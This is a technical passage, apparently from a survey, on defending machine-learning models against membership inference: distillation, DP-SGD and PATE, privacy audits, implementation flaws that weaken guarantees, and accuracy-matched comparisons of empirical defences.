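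A developer may be able to remove the texts a student would memorise before distillation. Borkar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify these texts from how compressible each one is and how well the teacher predicts it. The classifier found every such text in its test set and wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the others, or roughly 2,000 harmless texts per million. Training it requires an earlier student whose memorised texts are known. When they removed the 706 memorised texts and distilled again, the new student memorised four.

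These figures measure memorisation, which is much rarer than membership leakage. A model can reveal that a text was in its training set without being able to recite it, so a memorisation rate of 0.07% doesn't mean that the other 99.93% of texts are safe from membership inference. The same setting can also affect the two differently. Borkar and colleagues found that a higher temperature reduced memorisation, whereas Jagielski and colleagues found that it helped membership attacks.

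### Known conditions of failure

**Overlap between the two datasets.** Jagielski and colleagues put the near-duplicates back into CIFAR-10 and attacked the teacher records that had a close copy in the student set. The attack that uses only the teacher's predictions on student images became clearly stronger on these records. The teacher labels the copy much as it would label the original, so the student receives the memorised prediction almost directly. They advise removing from the teacher's set any record with a near-copy in the student's. This addresses leakage through near-copies, but it would not protect records like the parrot, which had no near-copy.

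Unusual and mislabelled records are the most exposed in the teacher and tend to stay the most exposed in the student. Reducing leakage from the teacher, for example by training it with differential privacy, should therefore help. PATE, an older design, gives a formal privacy guarantee by adding noise to the votes of several teachers.

Sometimes the sensitive records are the ones that the student trains on. A hospital might label its patients' records with a large public model and train a small model on the result. The data-processing inequality gives no protection here because the student trains directly on the records, so any protection has to come from the attacker's ignorance of the teacher. Jagielski and colleagues tested attackers who knew the exact teacher, attackers who knew only that it was one of a few models, and attackers who had to train a substitute on similar data. The attack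 was weaker when the attacker knew less, but even with a substitute it reached a true-positive rate of up to 1% on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ten times the rate for guessing.

This casts doubt on Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's claim that, with DMP, attackers could not confidently tell which reference records the developer had used. They acknowledge that these records may be sensitive too, but they relied on the same older attacks as in their main tests, so the reference set needs a new test with LiRA.

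Developers use self-distillation to improve accuracy or shrink a model, commonly training the teacher and the student on the same records. Jagielski and colleagues varied how much the student learned from the teacher's predictions rather than the original labels. More weight on the predictions made the LiRA attack slightly stronger, probably because the second round of training reinforces what the teacher has already memorised. SELENA avoids this by taking each label from teachers that haven't trained on the record.

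## Differential privacy: what the guarantee covers and when it fails

Regularisation and distillation don't guarantee protection against stronger attacks. Differential privacy provably limits the success of any membership inference attack, but the limit is useful only if ε is small and holds only if the code meets the proof's assumptions. The two training methods with such a proof are DP-SGD, which nearly everyone uses, and PATE, a form of distillation.

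### How DP-SGD works

DP-SGD is ordinary SGD with a cap on each record's influence and enough noise to hide what remains. For a dataset of $n$ records, each training step goes like this:

1. Build a batch by including each record independently with probability $q$. Researchers call this Poisson sampling.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a bound $C$, scale it down to length $C$.
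4. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate.
5. Divide by the expected batch size, $qn$, and move the weights by the learning rate times the result.

One record can shift the sum in step 4 by at most $C$, and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma C$ in any given direction. With $\sigma = 1$, that maximum shift is about the size of a typical fluctuation in the noise. The record is also missing from most batches, and the attacker doesn't know which ones include it.

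The remaining job is to add up the privacy cost over all $T$ steps. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, set out the usual method, which measures the cost ρ of one step using Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The divergence has an adjustable order α > 1. Costs at the same order simply add up, and the total converts to

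$$\varepsilon = T\rho + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha - 1}$$

Software called a privacy accountant tries many values of α and keeps the smallest ε.

A rougher formula, from Zhiqi Bu and colleagues, is easier to reason with. Telling whether DP-SGD trained on a record is about as hard as telling apart two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose means differ by

$$\mu \approx q\sqrt{T\,(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1)}$$

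Gaussian differential privacy describes the guarantee with a single number, μ. Training on 50,000 records with batches of about 500 (q = 0.01), 100 passes over the data (T = 10,000) and σ = 1 gives μ ≈ 1.3, which corresponds to ε ≈ 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Doubling the noise lowers ε to about 2. The approximation tends to underestimate ε slightly, so a published value should come from a proper privacy accountant.

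### Two limits on every attack

Besides the limit TPR ≤ $e^{\varepsilon}$ × FPR + δ, the definition gives a second one, from the models on which the attacker answers "non-member". The definition holds with the two datasets in either order, so

$$1 - \text{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}(1 - \text{TPR}) + \delta$$

and rearranging gives

$$\text{TPR} \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1 - \delta - \text{FPR})$$

Both bounds hold at once, so the smaller one limits the attack's true positive rate. At an FPR of 0.1%, the first bound is tighter until ε reaches about 6.9, and the second is tighter above that. Both apply to black-box, label-only and white-box attacks.

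The pair (ε, δ) leaves out a lot of what the accountant knows, however. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, note that Gaussian differential privacy describes DP-SGD well. It gives its own limit,

$$\text{TPR} \le \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}) + \mu\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. The table compares the two at an FPR of 0.1%, with δ = 10⁻⁵ and the μ that matches each ε.

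| ε | Highest TPR that (ε, δ) allows | Highest TPR under the matching μ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 14% |

At ε = 8, the published pair alone doesn't rule out an attack that finds practically every member. The whole curve for the same training run limits such an attack to about one member in thirteen. The right-hand column is exact only if the algorithm satisfies the Gaussian condition, which DP-SGD with small random batches does approximately. Even so, the gap between the two bounds is a good reason for developers to publish σ, q and T alongside ε, so that anyone can recompute the curve.

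### PATE: distillation with a proof

PATE stands for private aggregation of teacher ensembles. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues introduced it in 2016 for developers who have private labelled records and some public unlabelled ones. The developer splits the private records into separate groups, trains one teacher on each group, and asks all the teachers to vote on the class of each public record. The student trains on the public records, labelled with

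$$\arg\max_c \big(n_c + \text{noise}\big)$$

where $n_c$ is the number of votes for class $c$. The developer releases only the student.

A private record belongs to one group, so it can affect only one teacher and change only one vote, which at worst takes a vote from one class and gives it to another. If the noise follows a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked curve with exponential tails) of scale $b$, each label has a privacy loss of at most ε = 2/b, and the losses add up across labels. Nothing the student later does with the labels adds to the total, because processing a private result without going back to the data can't weaken the guarantee.

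With $b = 20$, each label adds at most 0.1 to ε, so 100 labels add at most 10. The actual privacy loss is usually far lower. If 240 of 250 teachers vote "cat", changing one vote almost never changes the winner, and a finer analysis uses this to calculate a smaller ε. On handwritten digits, Papernot and colleagues labelled 100 images at a total ε of about 2, and their student reached 98% accuracy. The finer ε depends on the private votes, so publishing it can reveal a little about them.

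PATE avoids the leak that Aerni and colleagues found in SELENA, where a mislabelled record reached the student through the label of its near-copy. A private record in PATE can also influence the label of a similar public one, but only by changing one teacher's vote, and the privacy accounting includes this influence every time. Splitting the data weakens the teachers, since 250 teachers sharing 60,000 images get 240 each. The guarantee covers only the private records. The student trains directly on the public ones, so they must really be public.

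### Who the proof defends against

Real attacks on DP-SGD models usually succeed much less often than the limits allow. The proof has to cover an attacker who sees every noisy gradient, as well as the worst possible dataset and record. In effect, the worst record is one whose gradient always has length $C$ and points in a direction that no other record's gradient shares. An outsider who downloads a finished model sees none of the intermediate steps, and a photograph rarely produces gradients like that.

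Modi and colleagues classify attackers by whether they see all the training steps or only the final model, and by whether they can only insert a record, such as a chosen image, or can dictate the gradient itself. A developer who computes the gradients in-house and publishes no intermediate checkpoints limits attackers to the weaker position in both respects.

Theorists have proved that, for some kinds of training, hiding the intermediate steps gives extra privacy. For ordinary deep networks, the evidence for this extra privacy comes mostly from audits.

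### How an audit turns an attack into a number

An audit runs the two limits backwards. Training many models with and without a chosen record gives the attack's TPR and FPR, and the true ε must then satisfy

$$\varepsilon \ge \max\left\{\log\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}},\ \log\frac{1-\text{FPR}-\delta}{1-\text{TPR}}\right\}$$

An attack that detects a member record 4% of the time at an FPR of 0.1% proves that ε is at least 3.7, but it gives no upper bound on ε because a better attack could exist.

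The auditor must estimate the attack's error rates cautiously because they come from a limited number of models, and this limits the ε an audit can prove. With 500 models trained on the record and 500 trained without it, even an attack that makes no mistakes proves only ε ≥ 4.9 at 95% confidence. To get past this limit, auditors assume the whole trade-off curve is Gaussian and fit its parameter μ. Modi and colleagues warn that this assumption can inflate the estimate.

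Dorseuil and colleagues found a second source of inflation. Many audits try every threshold on the attack's scores and report the highest ε, using a confidence interval that is valid only for a threshold fixed in advance. In their simulations, the ε reported at a nominal 95% confidence exceeded the true value in up to 19.4% of audits, so a regulator using this procedure could wrongly accuse a developer with correct code about one time in five. Using more samples made the problem worse.

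The remedy is to choose the threshold on some of the scores and compute the bound on the rest. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest repeating this over five splits, with a stricter confidence level to correct for taking the best of them. They recomputed six earlier audits. Five had used the same scores for the threshold and the bound, and for these the best valid bound was 5% to 93% lower than before. The sixth had used a valid but inefficient method, and its bounds rose by up to 40%.

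The bootstrap analysis in Melis and colleagues' toolkit reports the highest upper confidence limit over all thresholds. This gives developers a cautious warning, but it is not a proven lower bound on ε.

### How the gap closes

The table gives the corrected results for four of these audits. Each figure is the largest ε the audit could prove, averaged over 16 repetitions.

| What the attacker can do | Proven ε = 1 | Proven ε = 4 | Proven ε = 8 |
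|---|---|---|---|
| Plant a crafted record and query the final model (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.20 | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| Query the final model after training from worst-case starting weights (CIFAR-10) | 0.16 | 2.74 | 8.06 (at ε = 10) |
| See the starting and final weights and dictate one record's gradients (housing data) | 0.49 | 3.01 | 6.60 |
| See every step of training (CIFAR-10) | 0.04 | 1.84 | 5.38 |

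Under ordinary conditions, a black-box attacker learns much less than the proof allows. When the starting weights are worst-case or the attacker controls the gradients, the measured ε comes within about a fifth of the proven ε at large privacy budgets. The analysis of DP-SGD is therefore nearly tight for strong attackers, and better accounting is unlikely to show that a large ε protects well against them.

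The last row looks out of order, since that attacker sees the most. The rows differ in data, models and statistical methods, and the last row's original, uncorrected figure was 6.83 at ε = 8. The valid methods are also conservative, so they understate what the attack achieved. At ε = 1, none of the four audits proves much.

Training hundreds of models for one audit takes a lot of compute, so one-run audits use a single training run. They include each of thousands of canaries with probability one half and count how often the attacker correctly guesses whether a canary was included. When δ = 0, the chance of guessing correctly for any one canary is at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, which is 73% at ε = 1 and 98% at ε = 4, so too many correct guesses disprove the claimed ε. With 5,000 canaries and access to every training step, one such audit proved a lower bound on ε of about 3.1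 for a model with a proven upper bound of 8, and a version using a Gaussian analysis raised the lower bound to 4.4. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) reports tighter bounds with 100 canaries than earlier methods achieve with nearly 2,500.

The measured leakage also depends on the choice of canary. Modi and colleagues audited CIFAR-10 models with a proven ε of 10, using only the final model. A mislabelled image gave a measured ε of 0.47, an image altered to fool the classifier gave 1.14, and a record built along the direction in which the training data varies least gave 2.93. An evaluator who tried only mislabelled images, which are excellent canaries for undefended models, would have underestimated the leakage by a factor of six.

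Modifying DP-SGD can lower the measured ε without changing the proven one. In one modification, the algorithm scores every record by the size of its gradient after each pass over the data and drops the five highest-scoring records in each class, removing a tenth of CIFAR-10 by the end of training. Each score depends only on the record and on weights that are already private, so the proven ε stays at 10. The measured ε for the strongest canary fell from 2.93 to 0, while test accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 70.9%. Two algorithms with the same guarantee can therefore leak very different amounts to a realistic attacker. However, the filtered version still guarantees only ε = 10 against stronger attacks, and it discards the unusual records.

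### Attacks on noisier and noisier models

Brännvall trained classifiers with clipping and increasing amounts of noise, trained shadow models in the same way, and ran LiRA, RMIA and BaVarIA against the classifiers. The attacks targeted ordinary records, whereas audits plant special ones. Each cell gives the test accuracy, then the best attack's TPR at an FPR of 1%.

| Dataset | No noise | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 |
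|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.1%, 15.6% | 71.6%, 4.9% | 71.2%, 3.8% | 54.1%, 1.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.0%, 9.3% | 27.7%, 2.8% | 26.4%, 2.4% | 9.0%, 1.2% |
| Location check-ins | 66.4%, 15.3% | 64.6%, 8.4% | 55.8%, 3.6% | 7.1%, 1.5% |
| Purchase-100 | 89.6%, 2.1% | 87.3%, 1.7% | 86.4%, 1.6% | 77.3%, 1.2% |

Only the last column has a meaningful guarantee, with ε between 5.7 and 8.9. Attacks there perform close to random guessing, but so does the classifier for check-ins. In the middle columns, ε ranges from over a thousand to over a million, which is too large for the guarantee to rule out any attack. Yet on CIFAR-10, the smallest amount of noise cut the best attack's true-positive rate by two thirds and lowered accuracy by 4.5 points.

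The protection at σ = 0.01 can't come from the guarantee. At that noise level DP-SGD is in effect a regulariser, and the evidence for it is empirical, as it is for weight decay or dropout. For this reason, Aerni and colleagues compare empirical defences with a DP-SGD model whose guarantee is vacuous. The figures are also averages, so mislabelled or unusual records may be much less safe at σ = 0.01. At σ = 1 the guarantee covers these records too, but only at an ε of 6 to 9.

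A second test concerns diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) presents an attack that queries the model's noise predictions around a candidate image. It measures how far the image lies from the training images the model appears to be reconstructing, and how spread out those training images are. Do and Alabi trained a face generator on 1,000 photographs, once normally and three times with DP-SGD at ε = 1, 4 and 10, and compared their attack with four older ones.

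Against the ordinary model, AUCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.87, and the new attack found 22.4% of the members at an FPR of 1%. Against the private models, every attack's AUC lay between 0.48 and 0.53, and no TPR exceeded 1.8%. The results showed no trend from ε = 1 to ε = 10. This is good evidence that the private models protect ordinary records even against a much stronger attack, but the test is too coarse to rank the three privacy budgets, since one photograph changes the TPR by 0.2 points. The test also didn't measure image quality, so it doesn't show how good a face generator trained on 1,000 photographs at ε = 1 can be.

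### Getting the accuracy back

The formula for μ shows where the accuracy goes. The noise in the averaged gradient has a standard deviation of $\sigma C/(qn)$. When σ is well above 1, μ is roughly $q\sqrt{T}/\sigma$, and substituting this gives

$$\text{noise per step} \approx \frac{C\sqrt{T}}{\mu\, n}$$

The noise is inversely proportional to the number of training records, and training for fewer steps also reduces it. Brännvall's results fit this. The accuracy of the check-in classifier, trained on about 2,500 records, collapsed, while that of the Purchase-100 classifier, trained on about 100,000, fell by 12 points.

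Large batches help because the formula does not hold when σ is small. With 50,000 records, 10,000 steps and a target of ε = 8, batches of 500 need a σ of about 0.87, which makes the noise per step $0.0017C$. Batches of 5,000 need a σ of 6, but they lower the noise by about 30%, to $0.0012C$, with ten times the computation. Even larger batches bring almost no further benefit unless the developer also takes fewer steps.

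Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each image's activations using averages over the batch. One record can therefore alter the gradients of all the others, so clipping no longer caps that record's influence. Developers replace it with group normalisation, which uses averages within a single image. This switch was the main reason why Brännvall's image classifiers were 12.7 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 27.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100 than in the ordinary pipeline, before any noise was added.

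Two further techniques can improve accuracy without weakening the privacy guarantee, though neither is certain to help. The first computes gradients for several altered copies of an image and averages them before clipping, so each image still contributes only one clipped gradient. The second releases a running average of the weights over many steps, which smooths out some of the noise. The privacy proof already assumes that the attacker sees the weights at every step, so releasing their average reveals nothing more. In Modi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments with a small network, using four copies per image lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3 points at every ε from 2 to 10. Averaging over copies probably needs a larger network and retuned training settings.

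The biggest gain comes from pretraining on public data, because the network then needs fewer private steps to reach a good solution.

Modi and colleagues' own models, trained from scratch without these refinements, give a sense of the ordinary trade-off:

| Dataset | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97.4% | 98.4% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Purchase-100 | 74.5% | 84.1% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
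| CIFAR-10, larger network | 52.5% | 61.8% | 70.1% | 71.4% |

The best results they cite are still from 2022, when Soham De and colleagues at DeepMind combined all the techniques above. Without extra data, De and colleagues reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, and the best figure from any group at ε ≈ 1 was about 60%. The best non-private models exceed 99%. With pretraining, De and colleagues reached 86.7% on ImageNet at ε = 8 and 83.8% at ε = 0.5, which is close to ordinary training. But the pretraining images came from a collection internal to Google, so the privacy guarantee is sufficient only if nobody in that collection needs protection.

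Google's VaultGemma is the reference point for differentially private language models. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui et al., 2026) cites it as a recent example of differentially private training at scale. Google trained the one-billion-parameter model from scratch with an ε of at most 2. Google reports that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier.

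### When ε or δ is too large

The easiest failure to spot is an ε too large to give a meaningful guarantee, as in Brännvall's σ = 0.1 models. Budgets between about 4 and 10 are harder to judge, because the published (ε, δ) pair can allow far more attack success than the full privacy curve does.

δ needs the same attention. Suppose a program picks one of $n$ records at random and publishes it in full. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, because any particular record comes up with only that probability. Somebody is exposed every time. A δ close to 1/n, which is what Brännvall's experiments used, is therefore too generous for a real release, and δ should be much smaller than that.

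### Several records for one person

The guarantee covers one record, but people often contribute several. Applying the definition once per record shows that the guarantee for a group of $k$ records weakens to $k\varepsilon$, with a larger δ. If a model is trained at ε = 1, someone with one photograph in the training set faces a TPR of at most 0.27% at an FPR of 0.1%. With five photographs the limit is 14.9%, and with ten it is almost 100%.

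Do and Alabi kept all photographs of the same person on the same side of their split between members and non-members because DP-SGD's guarantee for single images doesn't cover the link between them. The same problem arises with copies, such as near-duplicate images in CIFAR-10 or repeated entries for one patient in a hospital database. VaultGemma's guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a fact is well protected if it appears in one sequence but not if it appears in hundreds.

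To make the guarantee cover everything a person contributed, the developer samples people instead of records, adds up each person's gradients and clips the total. This lowers accuracy, because $n$ in the noise formula becomes the number of people rather than the number of records.

### Code that differs from the analysis

The standard accounting assumes Poisson sampling, but many developers quote the ε for Poisson sampling when they have instead shuffled the dataset and cut it into equal batches, which is faster. Modi and colleagues describe this as common practice, and Wang and colleagues cite work by Chua and others that documents it. The two methods aren't equivalent, because shuffling uses each record exactly once per pass over the data, which an attacker can rely on, while Poisson sampling may leave a record out of a whole pass. When Annamalai and colleagues audited shuffled training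 in 2024, they found cases in which developers had overstated their privacy by up to a factor of four, though the gap depended heavily on the settings.

Wang and colleagues examine a subtler mismatch in step 5. The usual proof covers the noisy sum of gradients, but most code divides this sum by a number that depends on the size of the dataset. Adding a record changes the divisor, which rescales the noise in every weight. Going from four records to five changes the spread of the noise by a fifth, which anyone who can see thousands of weights can easily measure. In their audits of single training steps on four or five images, all four implementations leaked more than the claimed guarantee allowed.

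This matters much less for a large dataset. With a model of 1.5 million weights, an attacker can estimate the spread of the noise in one step to within about 0.06%, while one record in 60,000 changes that spread by 0.002%. But these changes accumulate over thousands of steps, and the theoretical analysis by Wang and colleagues still finds that several implementations give a weaker guarantee than claimed at that dataset size.

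Successive versions of Opacus, Meta's widely used DP-SGD library, have used three different divisors to average the noisy gradient sum. The latest rounds the expected batch size down to a whole number. With a sampling rate of 0.1, going from 999 records to 1,000 raises that divisor from 99 to 100, an increase of about 1% when the dataset has grown by only 0.1%. An earlier audit of Opacus measured an ε of about 2.5 on a small dataset when the library's accountant reported 1.2. Dividing by a fixed number that the developer chooses without looking at the data removes the problem.

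### Tuning that nobody counts

A published ε normally covers one training run, but developers rarely settle on a model in one run. Modi and colleagues, for example, chose their learning rates by a grid search on test accuracy and reported the ε of the final configuration. This is harmless in a benchmark, where the data is public. With private data, every trial run uses the records, and so does the choice between runs. If twenty runs at ε = 1 all influence what the developer releases, simple addition gives a total ε of 20.

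Papernot and Thomas Steinke showed in 2021 that choosing settings from non-private training runs can reveal private information, since an outlier can determine which setting performs best. Developers can tune privately without adding up the privacy loss of every run. Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar proved in 2019 that a developer who repeats a private algorithm a random number of times and releases only the best result can keep the total privacy loss at about three times that of one run. Tuning on similar public data adds no privacy loss. A reader comparing two published values of ε should check which of these methods, if any, the developers used.

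### Who pays for the noise

Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2019 that DP-SGD lowers accuracy most for groups that the training data under-represents. Their gender classifier for photographs was much less accurate for black faces than for white ones, and the gap was wider than in the same model trained without DP-SGD.

Clipping and noise in DP-SGD both limit what a model learns from unusual records and small groups. The model fits unusual records badly, so they produce large gradients, which clipping cuts down the most. A small group's gradients add up to a small total, which the noise then swamps.

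Some of the accuracy loss for small groups follows from the guarantee itself. At ε = 1, five records together can't influence the model more than ε = 5 allows, whether they are five photographs of one person or the records of five patients with the same rare disease. The same bound that lets an attacker learn more about the person in the photographs therefore limits what the model can learn from the patients. Better engineering can't remove this limit, so a developer can only collect more records from the group or accept a larger ε. Average test accuracy hides the effect, so anyone judging a private model needs the accuracy for each group separately.

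## Comparing the defences at equal accuracy

People who propose regularisation or distillation as a defence usually justify it by pointing to the accuracy that DP-SGD loses. Checking this justification requires comparing the defences on equal terms, which is hard because a defence can look more private than others if it is less accurate or if nobody has attacked it properly.

### What has to be equal

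Test accuracy matters most, so the evaluator chooses a test accuracy that a developer would accept, adjusts the strength of each defence until its model just reaches it, and then attacks all the models. The evaluator could instead match leakage and compare accuracy, but this is misleading when the attack is weak. Such an attack does little better than guessing against both a mild defence and a severe one, so the severe one seems to lose accuracy for no benefit, even if it is the only one that works. Two or three accuracy targets are better than one, because gaining the last point of accuracy can reduce privacy far more than gaining the points before it.

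The defences should also be compared on the same training set, using networks of the same type and size. The networks can't be identical, because DP-SGD can't use batch normalisation. Li, Li and Ribeiro (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models*, trained a small undefended network on 10,000 CIFAR-100 images and then on 30,000. Their best attack was right 81.7% of the time with 10,000 images and 69.4% with 30,000. A small training set also hurts DP-SGD in particular, because its noise per step grows as the number of records falls.

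Some defences use data that others don't. Adversarial regularisation needs a reference set, and DMP needs a pool of unlabelled records. If one defence uses 25,000 additional images, the evaluator should let the others train or pretrain on them too. The evaluator should also run membership inference attacks on those images, which may be as sensitive as the rest of the training data.

Researchers know their own method best and often run the others with default settings, so a fair evaluator searches about as many settings for each defence. The comparison should also account for compute. SELENA trains 25 teachers and a student, and a developer could use the same compute to try many versions of an ordinary model. The evaluator also has to give the attacker the same level of access in every test and use the strongest known attack on each defence, which may differ between defences.

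### Four comparisons, three winners

Four comparisons from 2021 and 2022 show what happens when these conditions vary. Li and colleagues ranked their own regulariser above DP-SGD. Their regulariser combines mix-up with a penalty based on a statistical distance called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Mix-up trains the model on blends of two training records, with the labels blended in the same proportion. The penalty discourages the model from giving training records a different pattern of probabilities from validation records of the same class.

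Shejwalkar and Houmansadr ranked their distillation defence, DMP, above both DP-SGD and PATE. In *ML-DOCTOR*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) found DP-SGD safer than distillation. In *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR*, He, Li and colleagues (2022) compared six defences and ranked MMD with mix-up first.

| Study | Attack | Metric | DP-SGD's test accuracy | Undefended test accuracy | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
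| Li and colleagues | Best of seven black-box attacks | Attack accuracy minus 50% | A curve over many noise levels | 77.6% (CIFAR-10) | MMD with mix-up |
| Shejwalkar and Houmansadr | White-box attack of Nasr and colleagues | Attack accuracy | 52.2% at ε = 198.5 | 67.5% (CIFAR-10) | DMP |
| Liu and colleagues | Black-box and white-box attack classifiers | Attack accuracy | 34.7% at ε = 8.8 | 51.6% (STL10) | DP-SGD, for privacy |
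| He and colleagues | Best of nine black-box attacks | Attack accuracy | 50.2% at ε above 10⁹ | 69.3% (CIFAR-10) | MMD with mix-up |

All four rank the defences by average attack success, which says little about the most exposed records.

Li and colleagues came closest to comparing the defences on equal terms. They chose the largest MMD penalty that kept test accuracy within one point of the undefended model, tried mix-up with DP-SGD too, and plotted accuracy against attack success at many noise levels. But their method used a labelled validation set as large as the training set, and DP-SGD could have trained on that extra data.

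The reported figures suggest that the attacks missed some of the leakage. On CIFAR-100, the defence cut the accuracy of the best single-threshold attack from 81.8% to 61.7%. The accuracy of the only attack with a separate test for each record fell much less, from 71.1% to 63.3%, making it the strongest of the seven. LiRA also tests each record separately and is a far better attack, so it would probably have found more leakage.

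Li and colleagues left distillation out of their main comparison because it trained so badly. With settings from an earlier version of the DMP paper, AlexNet reached 55.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 65.3% without a defence, and the models for Purchase-100 and Texas-100 stayed below 3%. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own student lost only 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network, and 0.1 points on Texas-100. An accuracy below 3% on these datasets is a sign that training failed, so it can't be used to judge distillation as a defence.

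In the DMP comparison, leakage was roughly equal, with the white-box attack right 51.3% of the time against DMP and 51.7% against DP-SGD. DMP's model was 12.8 points more accurate than the DP-SGD model, which classified only 29.4% of test images correctly at ε = 6.8. But DMP also had 25,000 unlabelled images that DP-SGD didn't use, and the DP-SGD baseline was far from the best the method can do. A year later, De and colleagues reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD at ε = 8, though with a larger network and twice as many labelled images.

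Liu and colleagues tested the two defences on different networks, applying DP-SGD to a small network with two convolutional layers and distilling a 19-layer network into an 11-layer one. On STL10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, DP-SGD reduced the success of a black-box attack from 77.4% to 50.1% and lowered test accuracy by 17 points. Distillation reduced the success of the same type of attack from 68.2% to 61.6% without lowering test accuracy. The defences were at very different strengths, so these results can't show which one protects better at a given accuracy.

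Several choices in that study worked against DP-SGD's accuracy. The STL10 models had only about 3,250 training images. Liu and colleagues kept the batch size of 64 and the 300 passes over the data from ordinary training, although DP-SGD does better with large batches. Their version of distillation was also weak, because the student's loss included the original labels as well as the teacher's predictions.

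He and colleagues ran DP-SGD with so little noise that ε was 4.34 billion for one CIFAR-10 network, yet the average accuracy over four networks fell by 19 points. Noise that small can't explain such a loss. Aerni and colleagues later reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with about six times the noise multiplier, although they had five times as many training images and a recipe tuned for DP-SGD. The loss in He and colleagues' experiments probably came from clipping and from training settings that didn't suit DP-SGD.

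MMD with mix-up ranked first because it seemed to preserve accuracy. On CIFAR-100 it lost 1.7 points of accuracy, while DP-SGD lost 23.1. But on CIFAR-10 it lost 18.5 points, almost as many as DP-SGD. For this ranking, He and colleagues trained the models without data augmentation, and mix-up is itself a form of augmentation. In a separate test, ordinary augmentation reduced attack success more than any of the other defences and made the models more accurate.

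### The accuracy-matched experiment

Aerni and colleagues found that the original evaluations of the defences they studied never used a DP-SGD baseline above 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They therefore built their own baselines and reimplemented five empirical defences to run them all under the same conditions: HAMP, RelaxLoss, SELENA, data-free distillation, and a classifier on top of a self-supervised encoder trained with either SimCLR or MoCo.

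They ran their canary test on each defence, using an attack and canaries suited to it. All the models used one type of wide residual network, except the self-supervised ones, which needed a different network to become accurate enough. Where a defence had settings that trade accuracy for privacy, they chose the most private ones that kept test accuracy at 88% or more. Otherwise they kept the settings from the original papers.

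The DP-SGD baselines used the refinements of De and colleagues, with eight altered copies of each image. For the first baseline, Aerni and colleagues looked for the lowest ε that still allowed 88% accuracy. For the second, they aimed for 91%, mainly by using smaller batches and rescaling the noise. In an appendix, they describe a third attempt, which aimed for 92% and fell slightly short.

| DP-SGD baseline | Noise multiplier σ | Batch size | Passes over the data | Proven ε (δ = 10⁻⁵) |
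|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.2 | 2,048 | 200 | about 3,558 |
| 91% | 0.00625 | 64 | 16 | about 180 million |
| 92% (attempted) | 0.003125 | 64 | 25 | about 1.1 billion |

The next table lists the results in order of accuracy. Both leakage columns show the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. Test accuracy is for the models trained with canaries, which lowered it by at most about half a point.

| Defence | Test accuracy | Ordinary records | Canaries |
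|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| DP-SGD, 88% baseline | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| DP-SGD, 91% baseline | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, 92% attempt | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
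| No defence | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |

At about 88% accuracy, DP-SGD protects against membership inference much better than the empirical defences. HAMP, the best of them in this comparison, exposed more than ten times as many canaries as DP-SGD even to an attack that used only predicted labels, and RelaxLoss exposed 27 times as many.

SELENA and data-free distillation, the two empirical defences closest to the 91% baseline, exposed 5.5 and 7.6 times as many canaries as the baseline did. They were also 1.8 and 0.7 points more accurate, respectively, so this comparison isn't quite at equal accuracy.

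An evaluator who looked only at ordinary records would have concluded instead that data-free distillation was the better defence, because it leaked less on those records than the 91% baseline did and was more accurate.

### DP-SGD as an empirical defence

With ε in the thousands or millions, DP-SGD's guarantee does not rule out any realistic attack. One record can shift a training step by up to five standard deviations of the noise in the 88% baseline and up to 160 in the 91% baseline, so an attacker who saw every step could spot a well-chosen record immediately.

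Aerni and colleagues argue that DP-SGD with little noise is still a legitimate baseline. Empirical defences have no privacy proof, so it makes little sense to require one from DP-SGD when comparing them. The usual argument for accepting a defence without a proof is that real attackers are weaker than proofs assume, and this applies equally to the baseline. Engineers likewise rely on AES and SHA-3 without a proof that breaking them is as hard as a well-studied mathematical problem, although slower schemes have such proofs. Some organisations already use differential privacy with a weak guarantee, such as ε = 50.

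Aerni and colleagues found that the baseline needs about as much computing as the most efficient defences they tested. It also lets developers use the same tools whether the data requires a meaningful privacy guarantee or only resistance to known attacks, which takes much less noise.

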